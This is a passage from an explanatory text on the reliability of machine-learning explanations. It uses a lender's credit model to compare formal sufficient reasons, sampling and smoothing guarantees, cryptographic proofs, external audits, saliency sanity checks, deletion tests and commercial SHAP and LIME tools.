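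The importance of the worst case therefore depends on who is relying on the explanation and for what. A developer who follows up fifty leads can tolerate ten bad ones, but an applicant has only one letter and can't tell whether it is a bad one. If the letter is meant to advise on a third card, the lender can rerun the model with three cards instead of two and report the score.

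## Explanations that come with a proof

Rerunning the model with a third credit card shows how that change affects the prediction for one applicant, and the result holds however the model works inside. Other explanations also come with a guarantee, such as a logical proof, a bound from sampling or a cryptographic check. Each guarantee covers only one precise statement, which is often narrower than what the recipient wants to know.

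### Facts that fix a decision

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a small decision tree, which treats applications as follows:

| Income | Arrears | Time in current job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below £30,000 | Yes | Not checked | Refuse |
| Below £30,000 | No | Not checked | Approve |
| £30,000 or more | No | Not checked | Approve |
| £30,000 or more | Yes | Under two years | Refuse |
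| £30,000 or more | Yes | Two years or more | Approve |

An applicant earns £25,000, has arrears and has spent one year in the current job, so the tree refuses the loan. A *sufficient reason* for the refusal is a set of the applicant's feature values that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition as

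$$f(x_S;z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every possible input } z.$$

Here $x$ is the applicant and $S$ is the set of features held fixed. The mixed input takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. The whole application is always a sufficient reason, so researchers look for small ones.

A computer can find a sufficient reason by deletion. It starts with all three facts, drops them one at a time, and puts a fact back if the decision could change without it. The income can go, because the tree refuses anyone with arrears and one year in the job, whatever they earn. Dropping the arrears could change the decision to approval, so they stay. Dropping the time in the job leaves only the arrears, and the tree would approve someone with arrears who earns £40,000 and has five years in the job. The time in the job stays too, so the sufficient reason is "arrears and one year in the job".

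If the computer had tried to drop the time in the job first, it would have ended with "income of £25,000 and arrears". Both answers are minimal, because no other fact can be dropped from either. Either income or time in the job can be left free to vary, but not both. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn that checking two features separately does not justify letting both vary.

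Each check is quick on a tree. According to *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025), the check only involves holding the chosen features fixed and seeing whether every outcome the tree can still reach is the same. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features. Finding the smallest sufficient reason of all is much harder. Bassan and colleagues report that this is NP-hard even for a single tree, so no known method is fast on every tree.

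A sufficient reason is an anchor with a proof that it has no exceptions. Günther and colleagues found anchors of this kind informative for trees of any depth. From it, the applicant can correctly conclude that the tree will refuse anyone else who has arrears and one year in the job. But it is poor advice, because an applicant who waits another year in the same job will still be refused, since low income and arrears are enough for a refusal. The proof also doesn't show whether the refusal is correct, because it would hold even if the arrears actually belonged to a stranger.

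The guarantee covers the model's decision but not its confidence. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) computes sufficient reasons for boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small trees. For one person in a census dataset, the model's confidence was 0.98, but the five facts in the sufficient reason guaranteed a confidence of only 0.51 for anyone who matched on all five. Chagas and colleagues therefore search for the lowest confidence among all matching inputs and include enough facts to keep it above a chosen minimum. For the same person, a different set of six facts guaranteed 0.89.

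### From trees to neural networks

The computation is already practical for tree models. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) reports tests of two programs on 20 datasets, with a limit of 100 seconds per case. Both programs found a sufficient reason for every prediction of a single tree. For forests of 100 trees, the established program, PyXAI, still found one every time, while the new program succeeded in 57.7 per cent of cases. PyXAI also always finished for boosted trees, because it used a simpler test that adds up the worst case of each tree separately. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation can be longer than necessary because those worst cases may never occur together.

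Neural networks are much harder to explain this way because the time for a single check can grow exponentially with the network's size. Researchers usually prove a weaker statement, that the prediction stays the same if the features outside the explanation change only by a small, stated amount. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports results for a network with 230,000 activations (units that respond nonlinearly) that reads handwritten digits. The explanation kept 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours per image. For small colour photographs, the time was about seven hours. These are averages over three images.

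Worse, the checking program kept hitting its time limit. The 452 pixels were those it had failed to prove irrelevant, so nobody could tell whether any of them mattered. De Palma and colleagues propose reporting the unresolved pixels separately from those for which the program has found a change that alters the prediction. This way, the digits took 74 minutes each, and the program found such changes for an average of 207 pixels. On a network about a tenth of the size, it needed ten minutes.

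Boumazouza and colleagues save time by computing bounds on the network's output instead of checking it exactly. Bounds that rule out a change of class prove that the class cannot change, but if they are too loose, a pixel that isn't needed stays in the explanation. For a network that recognises traffic signs, this method cut the time from 185 seconds to 7.4 seconds, with slightly fewer pixels in the explanation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) takes a related approach by explaining a simplified network, built so that the proof also holds for the original.

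The bounds also worked on a deeper network for colour photographs, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. On average they cleared 476 of 1,024 pixels, leaving 548 that the network may have relied on. But the test allowed each colour value to change by only 2 steps out of 255. The certificate therefore covers imperceptible lightening or darkening of the cleared pixels, but not painting over them.

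### Guarantees from sampling

An explanation can be shorter if it is allowed a few exceptions. Bassan and colleagues define a probabilistic version of a sufficient reason, a set of features that, when fixed, keeps the decision the same with at least a stated probability as the other features vary over a stated population. Finding a minimal one is NP-hard even for a single decision tree, because fixing one more feature can lower the probability.

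With the lender's tree, adding a true fact about a refused applicant to the rule can lower the refusal rate. Suppose one applicant in three has a low income, one in five has been in the job for under two years, and all the features are independent. The tree then refuses 47 per cent of people with arrears. One refused applicant has arrears, one year in the job and an income of £40,000. If the income is added to the rule, the tree refuses only 20 per cent of the people the rule covers.

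Checking a rule that someone has already chosen is easy. The lender draws independent cases that satisfy the rule and runs the model on each. If the rule's precision were below 95 per cent, the probability that ninety cases all got the stated decision would be less than

$$0.95^{90}\approx 0.0099.$$

Ninety cases that all agree establish a precision of at least 95 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, however large the model is. Establishing 99 per cent precision with the same confidence takes 459 cases. The calculation assumes that the lender chose the rule before seeing the sample. If a program tries 100 rules and keeps any that pass, each bad rule has its own chance of passing. Testing every rule on 180 cases keeps the total risk at one per cent.

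The result holds only for the population that the lender sampled. Suppose nearly everyone with arrears who applied last year also had a low income, so the rule "arrears means refusal" passed the test. If the lender then starts advertising to well-paid staff, the model will approve many of the new applicants with arrears. The rule will no longer be precise, even though the model has not changed and the calculation was correct. Sampling each feature independently has a similar problem, since it tests the rule on a population that may not exist.

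Guarantees for attributions need stronger assumptions. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose each altered input for a LIME-like method to reduce the uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. They prove that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of features. But the proof assumes that the model's outputs near the case being explained follow a weighted sum plus random noise, so it limits the error from using too few samples but not the error from fitting a straight line to a curve.

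### Certified stability

Attributions can change a great deal when the input barely changes. One way to prevent this is to add noise deliberately and average it out. In *randomized smoothing*, a program adds random noise to the input many times, runs a classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, then the answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

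$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this to heatmaps by treating a map as a label for each pixel, such as "important" or "unimportant", and certifying the labels one by one.

With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.32. This is the total distance over the whole picture, so if all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit change equally, each can change by about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The certificate covers stability in the ordinary sense, but it requires many extra runs and applies to the smoothed map, not the original. It does not cover faithfulness, since a map that highlighted the same corner of every picture would be perfectly stable.

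*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) uses "stability" in a different sense, to mean that a prediction made from only the features an attribution selects stays the same when some of the masked features are restored. The paper smooths the model by averaging its output over random masks, each of which keeps any given feature with probability $\lambda$. Restoring a feature affects the output only under the masks that keep it, so it can change the average for a class by at most $\lambda$. If the leading class is ahead by 0.6 and $\lambda$ is one eighth, each restored feature can narrow the lead by at most 0.25, so restoring any two features won't change the prediction.

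A stability guarantee is closer to faithfulness, because it shows that the selected features are enough to produce the prediction and that adding a few more will not change it. But a model that sees only an eighth of the features at a time tends to be less accurate. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids heavy smoothing by sampling random additions and estimating how many leave the prediction unchanged. This works for any attribution method, though it allows some additions to change the prediction. The paper also reports that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. A certificate for a smoothed model covers the lender's decisions only if the lender uses that model to make them.

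### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that common attribution methods can do no better than guessing on many local questions. They recommend stating the question exactly and then evaluating the model repeatedly. For example, a lender who asks "Would a higher income change this decision?" has to decide which incomes to consider and what else should change along with income to make the question exact.

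An applicant earns £25,000, has arrears and has been in the job for three years. One run of the lender's tree at £35,000, with everything else unchanged, returns an approval, so a higher income can get this applicant approved. The same run for the earlier applicant, with one year in the job, returns a refusal, which rules out only £35,000. Checking every step of £500 up to £60,000 takes 70 runs, compared with the 500 that SHAP makes by default.

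Knowing something about the model can reduce the number of runs needed or rule out a pass at the untested incomes. The lender's tree treats all incomes from £30,000 upwards alike, so one run is enough. One run at £60,000 is also enough if the estimated chance of default never rises with income. For a smooth model, the lender may know only that the score changes by at most 0.02 per £1,000. Every income in the range is within £250 of a tested one, so its score is within 0.005 of a tested score. If all the tested scores are above 0.405, no income up to £60,000 would bring the applicant below the cut-off of 0.40. Without such knowledge, an untested income might still pass even after 70 refusals.

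The other half of the question is harder to settle by computation. The applicant with three years in the job may get a higher income by moving to a new employer, but that resets the time in the job to zero, and the tree's output is still a refusal, even at £35,000. The lender can test this case too, but only if someone thinks of it.

A direct query gives a faithful answer to the question asked, and the answer is likely to be useful because the applicant chose the question. It does not show that the decision was correct, or that next year's model will give the same answer. The applicant also has to trust the lender to report the result accurately.

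### Proof that the lender ran the stated method

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, let an applicant check an explanation without seeing the model. They use two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* is a short string that binds the lender to a particular set of model weights, the numbers learned in training, without revealing them. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a computation on secret data was correct and reveals nothing else about the data. The protocol works like this:

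1. The lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights and fixes the settings for LIME. It also commits to a secret random number. The general design of the network is public.
2. The applicant sends the input, along with a second random number.
3. The lender computes the prediction. A hash function (a scrambling procedure that anyone can repeat) uses the sum of the two random numbers to generate the altered inputs for LIME, so neither side can pick convenient ones. The lender runs the model on them and fits the weighted sum.
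4. The lender produces a proof that the hash function generated the altered inputs, that the committed model produced all the outputs, and that the fit is close to the best possible. For the fit, it supplies a lower limit on the error that any weighted sum could achieve. If the actual error is close to this limit, nobody needs to repeat the fitting.
5. The applicant receives the prediction, the explanation and the proof, and runs a program that checks the proof.

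Each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to make and at most 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. But the networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units, and LIME used 300 altered inputs instead of its default 5,000. The variant that Yadav and colleagues favour took an average of 1.17 minutes per proof, so a lender with 10,000 applications a day would need 195 hours of computing every day if it made the proofs one after another.

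The proof gives the applicant very strong evidence that the committed model and the stated method produced this explanation from this input. It doesn't show that the explanation is informative, because it certifies LIME's answer even when a weighted sum describes the model badly. For example, if the model refuses all 300 altered applicants, the weights reveal little about what would lead to an approval. Yadav and colleagues therefore also tested a version that first looks for a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there. Generating a proof for this version took 4.85 minutes.

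The proof cannot reveal a mistake in the credit-bureau record. The applicant has to see the complete row of features to know which input the proof covers. A dishonest provider can also give harmless-looking explanations for an unfair model, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that correct computation alone does not prevent this.

Their software can prove individual runs of a model as well as the whole LIME procedure. A lender could use it to certify the answer to an applicant's question about a higher income. Each income tested would need its own proof, but the applicant would get that answer instead of a set of weights.

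### Audits from outside

Without cryptography, people can still pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work out how many cases this takes in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024). Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and explanation for each, and cannot query the model further.

Here, an explanation is a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor has this form, and LIME and gradient methods have it implicitly. SHAP does not fit, because it specifies neither a region nor a rule. The auditor chooses an error threshold $\gamma$ and estimates the share of explanations whose rule disagrees with the model on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the cases in the region.

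To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. The important quantity is therefore the *locality* $\lambda$, the probability that a random case falls in the region, taken for the smallest region that the explainer uses. If $\epsilon$ is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a sample of up to

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

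cases is too small, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For every auditing method there is some model and some explainer for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method whose estimate is accurate with high probability, though never with certainty, on a sample of roughly $1/\epsilon_2^2+1/(\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2)$ cases, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the two tolerances. For small tolerances, both results grow in proportion to about $1/\lambda$.

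The anchor "low income and arrears" covered one applicant in thirty. An auditor with 2,700 random applications can expect it to cover about ninety of them, enough to test its precision. If an explanation applies to one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about 90 million applications to find ninety. With direct access to the model, the auditor could generate ninety cases that fit the explanation and test them immediately, however few applicants it covers.

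Tiny regions are hard to avoid when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. Any straight-line rule that applies within a ball around a case on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. They expect similar problems with explanations of images, but anchors for tables with few features can be practical to audit.

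Passing the audit would show only that the simple rules match the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider this match necessary for trust but not sufficient. They conclude that groups of users who see only decisions and explanations cannot guarantee even this match in complex cases, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow, which would make many of these methods unnecessary because the model is its own explanation. If a separate explanation agreed with a complex model everywhere, it could replace the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some people, who cannot tell that it is wrong for them. Rudin also disputes the assumption that simple models must be less accurate, especially when the data is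 a table of meaningful features, as with loan applications.

For example, an applicant who has the lender's tree as a five-row table can find the two sufficient reasons for a refusal and see what a higher income would change, without sampling or proving a theorem. The applicant still needs evidence that the lender used this table, and the table cannot show whose arrears are on the record.

One reply is that even a readable model can mislead. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) points out that the path through a decision tree can include superfluous conditions. For example, if a tree approves everyone without arrears, someone with a low income and no arrears could still follow the path "income below £30,000, no arrears" to an approval, and might think that the income mattered. This reply is fairly weak, because the deletion procedure removes such conditions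 quickly.

Size is a more serious problem. The same survey notes that for any classifier, some decision tree makes exactly the same decisions. With thirty yes-or-no features, that tree may need more than a billion endpoints, which is too many for it to be interpretable in any useful sense. Rudin's argument therefore depends on finding a model that is both small and accurate. This is plausible for many credit decisions, but much less so for photographs, where the features are individual pixels and no short table of them predicts well.

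Lenders may also object to publishing a model they have paid to develop, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect stiff resistance to any requirement to do so. But the lender's interest in secrecy gives an applicant no reason to prefer a secret model over a readable one that predicts repayment equally well.

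## Computational tests of feature attributions

When a model is too large to read and impractical to certify, its operator can still test its explanations by experiment. Several of these tests need only a computer. Each relies on an assumption about how a faithful explanation would behave, and most disputes about the results are about those assumptions.

### Scrambling the model

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heatmaps in two ways. First, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. Such a network gets over 95 per cent of its training images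 right but can only guess at new ones. If its heatmaps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot be showing what the second network learned about the labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any model. An outline of the right object looks like a plausible explanation, so the fault is hard to see by eye.

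With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, but randomising the top layers was enough to destroy the pattern of positive and negative values. Part of the shape comes from the formula, which multiplies an averaged slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background still looks like a digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the input's pattern into the map. They add that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

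Later work showed that a method can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the model. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their heatmaps may match even if the method is sound. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. On this task, the Guided Backpropagation maps for the trained and random networks differed clearly. They conclude that a more careful version of the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass it.

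Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further problems. The first is with the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch. They prove that unrelated noise gets a very low similarity, so a method that returned random dots would seem to do very well on the test. The second is that randomisation should leave part of a faithful map intact. The early layers of a network turn the picture into patterns, and if they do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it. When Binder and colleagues randomised only the later layers, the lake remained unimportant in the map, as it should have.

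The choice of measure can decide the result. *Playing the network backward*, a 2026 paper on a new attribution method, leaves out the structural index and cites Binder and colleagues. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that the built-in heatmap of a medical image model kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, on a scale where 1 means that two maps have the same proportions throughout. That similarity suggests a failure, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight, so the overlap is the better guide for a reader who looks only at the brightest areas.

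The weight-randomization test is almost too easy for LIME and SHAP, because these methods calculate attributions from the model's outputs. In *Playing the network backward*, LIME and a sampling version of SHAP gave every part of the picture the same value once all the weights were random, because the network's output no longer depended on which parts were visible. A lender that reports passing this test has shown little more than that its explanation software used the model's outputs.

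The randomisation test has a different meaning for trained explainers. In *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer for a detector that flags unusual links in a network of messages. The explainer reads the detector's internal values and ranks the evidence in 0.66 milliseconds, compared with 178 milliseconds for a method that searches afresh for each case. After they randomised the detector, the rankings still had a correlation of 0.272 with the originals. They say this is expected, because the explainer keeps its own trained weights and still produces an orderly ranking. They advise comparing test results only between explainers of the same kind.

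That explains the leftover correlation, but the correlation can still cause harm. If a lender replaced its model and forgot to retrain the explainer, the officer would keep seeing lists that partly reflected the old model. A method that queries the current model each time avoids this problem.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes a test in the opposite direction. Researchers change the inputs and the model together so that every prediction stays the same, then check that the explanation does too. Suppose a lender's score is 0.9 minus 0.02 for each £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £25,000. Multiplying slope by input, a simple attribution method, gives income −0.5. The lender then starts recording only the part of income above £20,000 and changes the formula to 0.5 minus 0.02 for each £1,000 of that amount. The applicant's score is still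 0.4, but income now gets −0.1. The change has moved the baseline from zero to £20,000, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran the test on Aurora, a weather-forecasting model, and the maps from every method collapsed once the whole network was randomised. The paper calls passing the test necessary for a trustworthy attribution but not enough to establish scientific validity.

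### Deleting the features that rank highest

A *deletion test* checks an explanation's ranking of features. Software removes the highest-ranked feature or replaces it with a neutral value, runs the model again, records the change in the output and continues down the list. If the explanation is faithful, the first removals should change the output most. The abstract of *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop talk, defines faithfulness this way and concludes that, by this definition, explanations of large networks trained in the usual way are consistently unfaithful.

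SHAP passes for the invented applicant with a low income and arrears. It ranked the arrears first, and removing them lowers the score more than removing the low income does. But suppose another model gives a score of 0.80 to anyone with arrears or a court judgment and 0.20 to everyone else. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the score unchanged. Removing one feature at a time would therefore make both seem irrelevant, although together they account for the whole refusal.

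The more common objection is that the score may fall only because the altered input is strange, as when software covers part of a photograph with a grey square. *XU-RS* (2026) credits this point to Hase and colleagues. In a table, if a lender sets an applicant's card balance to zero but leaves the next column at "95 per cent of limit used", the row describes an impossible applicant, and the training data does not determine how the model should score it.

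Comparing the result with random deletions helps, because they also produce strange inputs. Nekka and colleagues measured the fall in the detector's confidence as a percentage of the fall when they removed all the evidence. Removing a random fifth of the surrounding links gave 23 per cent. Removing the fifth that the slower search method ranked highest gave 34 per cent, a modest but consistent gain. Their trained explainer reached 32 per cent, but its results varied so much between training runs that its advantage over random deletion could be due to chance. The search method did worse than chance at finding the time period that mattered most to the detector.

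Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, *remove-and-retrain*, which *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) applies to its own heatmaps. Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, train a new network on these images and measure its accuracy. Deletions no longer make an image unlike the network's training data. A large fall in accuracy therefore shows that the deleted pixels held information that the remaining pixels could not replace.

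Tests that delete a feature and retrain measure a new model. Suppose a lender's model relies on annual income, and the explanation correctly ranks income first. Deleting income and retraining may not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use monthly salary. The explanation would then fail the test even though it was right about the model that made the decisions.

Deletion and randomisation tests can also produce opposite results. When Binder and colleagues replaced regions of pictures with blurred copies, which look less artificial than grey squares, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. It had done worse than both in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues point out that both tests create something implausible, since randomisation produces a half-random model and deletion produces a damaged picture. They reject randomisation as a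 way to rank methods, though they do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. Their results give an operator good reason to distrust any product chosen on only one of these scores.

### Planting a known answer

When researchers use scrambling or deletion to test an explanation, they have no known correct explanation to compare it with. They can avoid this problem by building a task in which only one part of the input determines the answer.

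Yona and Greenfeld placed two small photographs side by side, one from each of two groups of objects, and trained a network to name the object from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, only the espresso determines the label. Gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, whereas maps for networks without this training highlighted both photographs. In another task, they trained one network to name a digit and a second to name a shape drawn in the same image. The maps highlighted whichever object the network was trained to name. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original randomisation test, therefore highlighted the correct object in tasks where that object was known. However, the evidence consists of example pictures. The network trained on photographs was also only about 77 per cent accurate, so its reliance on the correct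 object is less certain than in the digit task.

A lender could plant a spurious feature in a similar way. Its developers might add a column for whether the application number is even, then alter the training data so that 90 per cent of defaulters have an even number and 90 per cent of other borrowers have an odd one. After training, they flip the column's value for some test applicants. If the scores change, the model relies on the column, and a faithful explanation should list it. The developers also need to train a second model on data in which the column has no link to default. A method that lists the column for both models is producing false positives.

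Even a good result would show only that people can use the explanation to find a feature they are already looking for. A reviewer who suspects nothing has to notice the feature and recognise that it should have no bearing on the outcome. An even application number at the top of a list of features would look odd to anyone, but a postcode might not. Heatmaps are further limited because they can only mark locations. Suppose one hospital treats the sickest patients and its scanner produces slightly blurred images. A network could use the blur, but because the blur covers the whole image, no highlighted region would lead a radiologist to suspect it.

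### Correlated inputs

A planted answer can also be a complete ranking of the features. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino generated two tables, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true order of importance. The features were independent in one table and correlated in the other, mostly weakly but in a few cases strongly, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20. Cickovic and Serafino say this pattern is typical of credit and economic data.

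They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network to each table. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two methods that describe a whole model, and repeated the exercise 500 times. To compare each ranking with the true one, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical. If feature $i$ is $d_i$ places away from its true position in a list of $n$, then

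$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The results clustered near 1 when the features were independent. With correlated features, the medians were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values.

To see what such a number can mean, take a list of ten features in which the most important one drops to last place and the other nine keep their order. One feature has moved nine places and nine have moved one place, so

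$$\rho=1-\frac{6(81+9)}{990}\approx0.45.$$

A refusal letter can therefore omit the main reason even when the value is well inside the reported range. Cickovic and Serafino saw this kind of error in many runs, where features among the true top three fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no importance took their places.

Some of the error that the post attributes to the explanation methods may come from the models. The true ranking describes how the data arose, but a model may learn something different from them, and an attribution describes what the model learned. Suppose default risk depends on income alone, and income has a correlation of 0.8 with salary. A linear regression with enough data will put nearly all the weight on income. A random forest may use both, because its trees often have to choose from only some of the features.

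Measure both features in standard deviations from the average, and take an applicant who is at 1 on each. If one model's output equals income and another's equals half of income plus half of salary, both give this applicant an output of 1. Their SHAP values are:

| Model | How the unknown feature varies | Income | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | Over everyone | 1.0 | 0 |
| Income only | Over people with the same known value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
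| Half income, half salary | Either way | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, salary receives credit even though the model never uses it. For normally distributed features, people with a salary of 1 have an average income of 0.8, so learning the salary first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. Learning it after the income adds nothing, so salary's attribution is the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4.

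All three rows are exact, and in each, income and salary together receive 1.0. This supports Cickovic and Serafino's suggestion to report groups of related features, although they warn that defining the groups can become a research task. Versions of SHAP that account for correlation require the joint distribution of the features or a map of what causes what, and Cickovic and Serafino consider them largely impractical for routine use.

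### Different lists for the same prediction

Operators can check whether explanations agree even when nobody knows the correct explanation. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading methods often disagree about the same prediction, across several kinds of model and data. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 per cent had encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

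A single method can give different explanations for the same prediction each time it is run. Chugh and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same cases and compared the top five features from each run. They divided the number of features that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. LIME averaged 0.645 on a German credit dataset. Two lists that share four of their five features score 4/6, or 0.67, so a typical rerun replaced roughly one of the five features. DLIME, a variant meant to be more stable, scored only 0.121 on the same data, which is equivalent to about one shared feature. Chugh and colleagues' own method scored 0.775.

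Stability does not guarantee faithfulness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that a program returning the same random list for every applicant would meet three of the four conditions in the paper's definition of reliability. Real explainers show a milder form of this problem. When Nekka and colleagues changed the inputs slightly, the rankings from their trained explainer changed much less than those from the search method, with average correlations of 0.913 and 0.538. But the trained explainer's explanations were no more faithful, as measured by deletion scores.

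Explanations may also differ because the models being explained differ. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies SHAP and LIME to groups of models that are almost equally accurate, shifts the inputs slightly and checks whether the attributions respond as expected. According to the paper, an unexpected response doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer failed.

### Commercial tools for credit refusals

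*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the explainability tools that companies offer to lenders, run by FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research centre, and researchers at Stanford. The researchers trained credit models on real credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 applicants whom one model would refuse. Five companies named the four features that contributed most to each refusal. The researchers added four versions of the open-source SHAP and LIME software, making nine sets of answers.

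Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues devised two tests. For the first, they found other applicants who closely matched the refused one on the four named features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse the look-alikes too. For the second, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and ran the model again. They compared both results with those for four features chosen at random:

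| How the four features were chosen | Look-alikes accepted, complex models | Look-alikes accepted, logistic regression | Accepted after the change, complex models | Accepted after the change, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

The best tools did well on the first test. The complex models, which used hundreds of features, would also have refused 96 per cent of the look-alikes chosen with SHAP's largest positive values. LIME was barely better than chance on those models in that test, but it did better than SHAP in the second test on logistic regression, a simple model whose weighted sum suits LIME's straight-line approximation.

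Ignoring the sign of SHAP values made a large difference. Two tools ranked features by the size of the value alone, and the worse of them let through 24 per cent of look-alikes. If a good income lowers an applicant's predicted risk by 0.20 and arrears raise it by 0.15, ranking by size puts the income first among the reasons for refusal.

The look-alike test uses real applicants, so it avoids the objection to unfamiliar inputs. But a feature can pass it merely by being correlated with the real reason. If the model relies on missed mortgage payments and the tool names missed card payments, most people with the same card record may still be refused. The second test partly addresses this, because Blattner and colleagues also changed the features most closely correlated with the named ones. For the complex models, changing the features with SHAP's largest positive values always had more effect.

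Agreement between the tools was weaker. For the complex models, two tools that both used the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 features out of four, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of the disagreement was about detail, since one tool might name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When the researchers grouped the features into 14 broad categories, the SHAP tools agreed on 2.25 out of four. These results seem more favorable to SHAP than Cickovic and Serafino's, but the tests were easier to pass. A tool could beat random features and find applicants who would also be refused without ranking the features correctly.

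The tools were much less successful at showing applicants how to get approved. Blattner and colleagues asked companies to suggest changes, ideally no more than four, that each applicant could make within a year. The suggested changes would have got 80 per cent of applicants approved by the logistic regression but only 27 per cent by the complex neural network. The most successful tool for that network reached 73 per cent by suggesting an average of 538 changes per applicant. For more than a third of applicants, the changes suggested for the complex models involved none of the features that the same company had given as reasons for the refusal.

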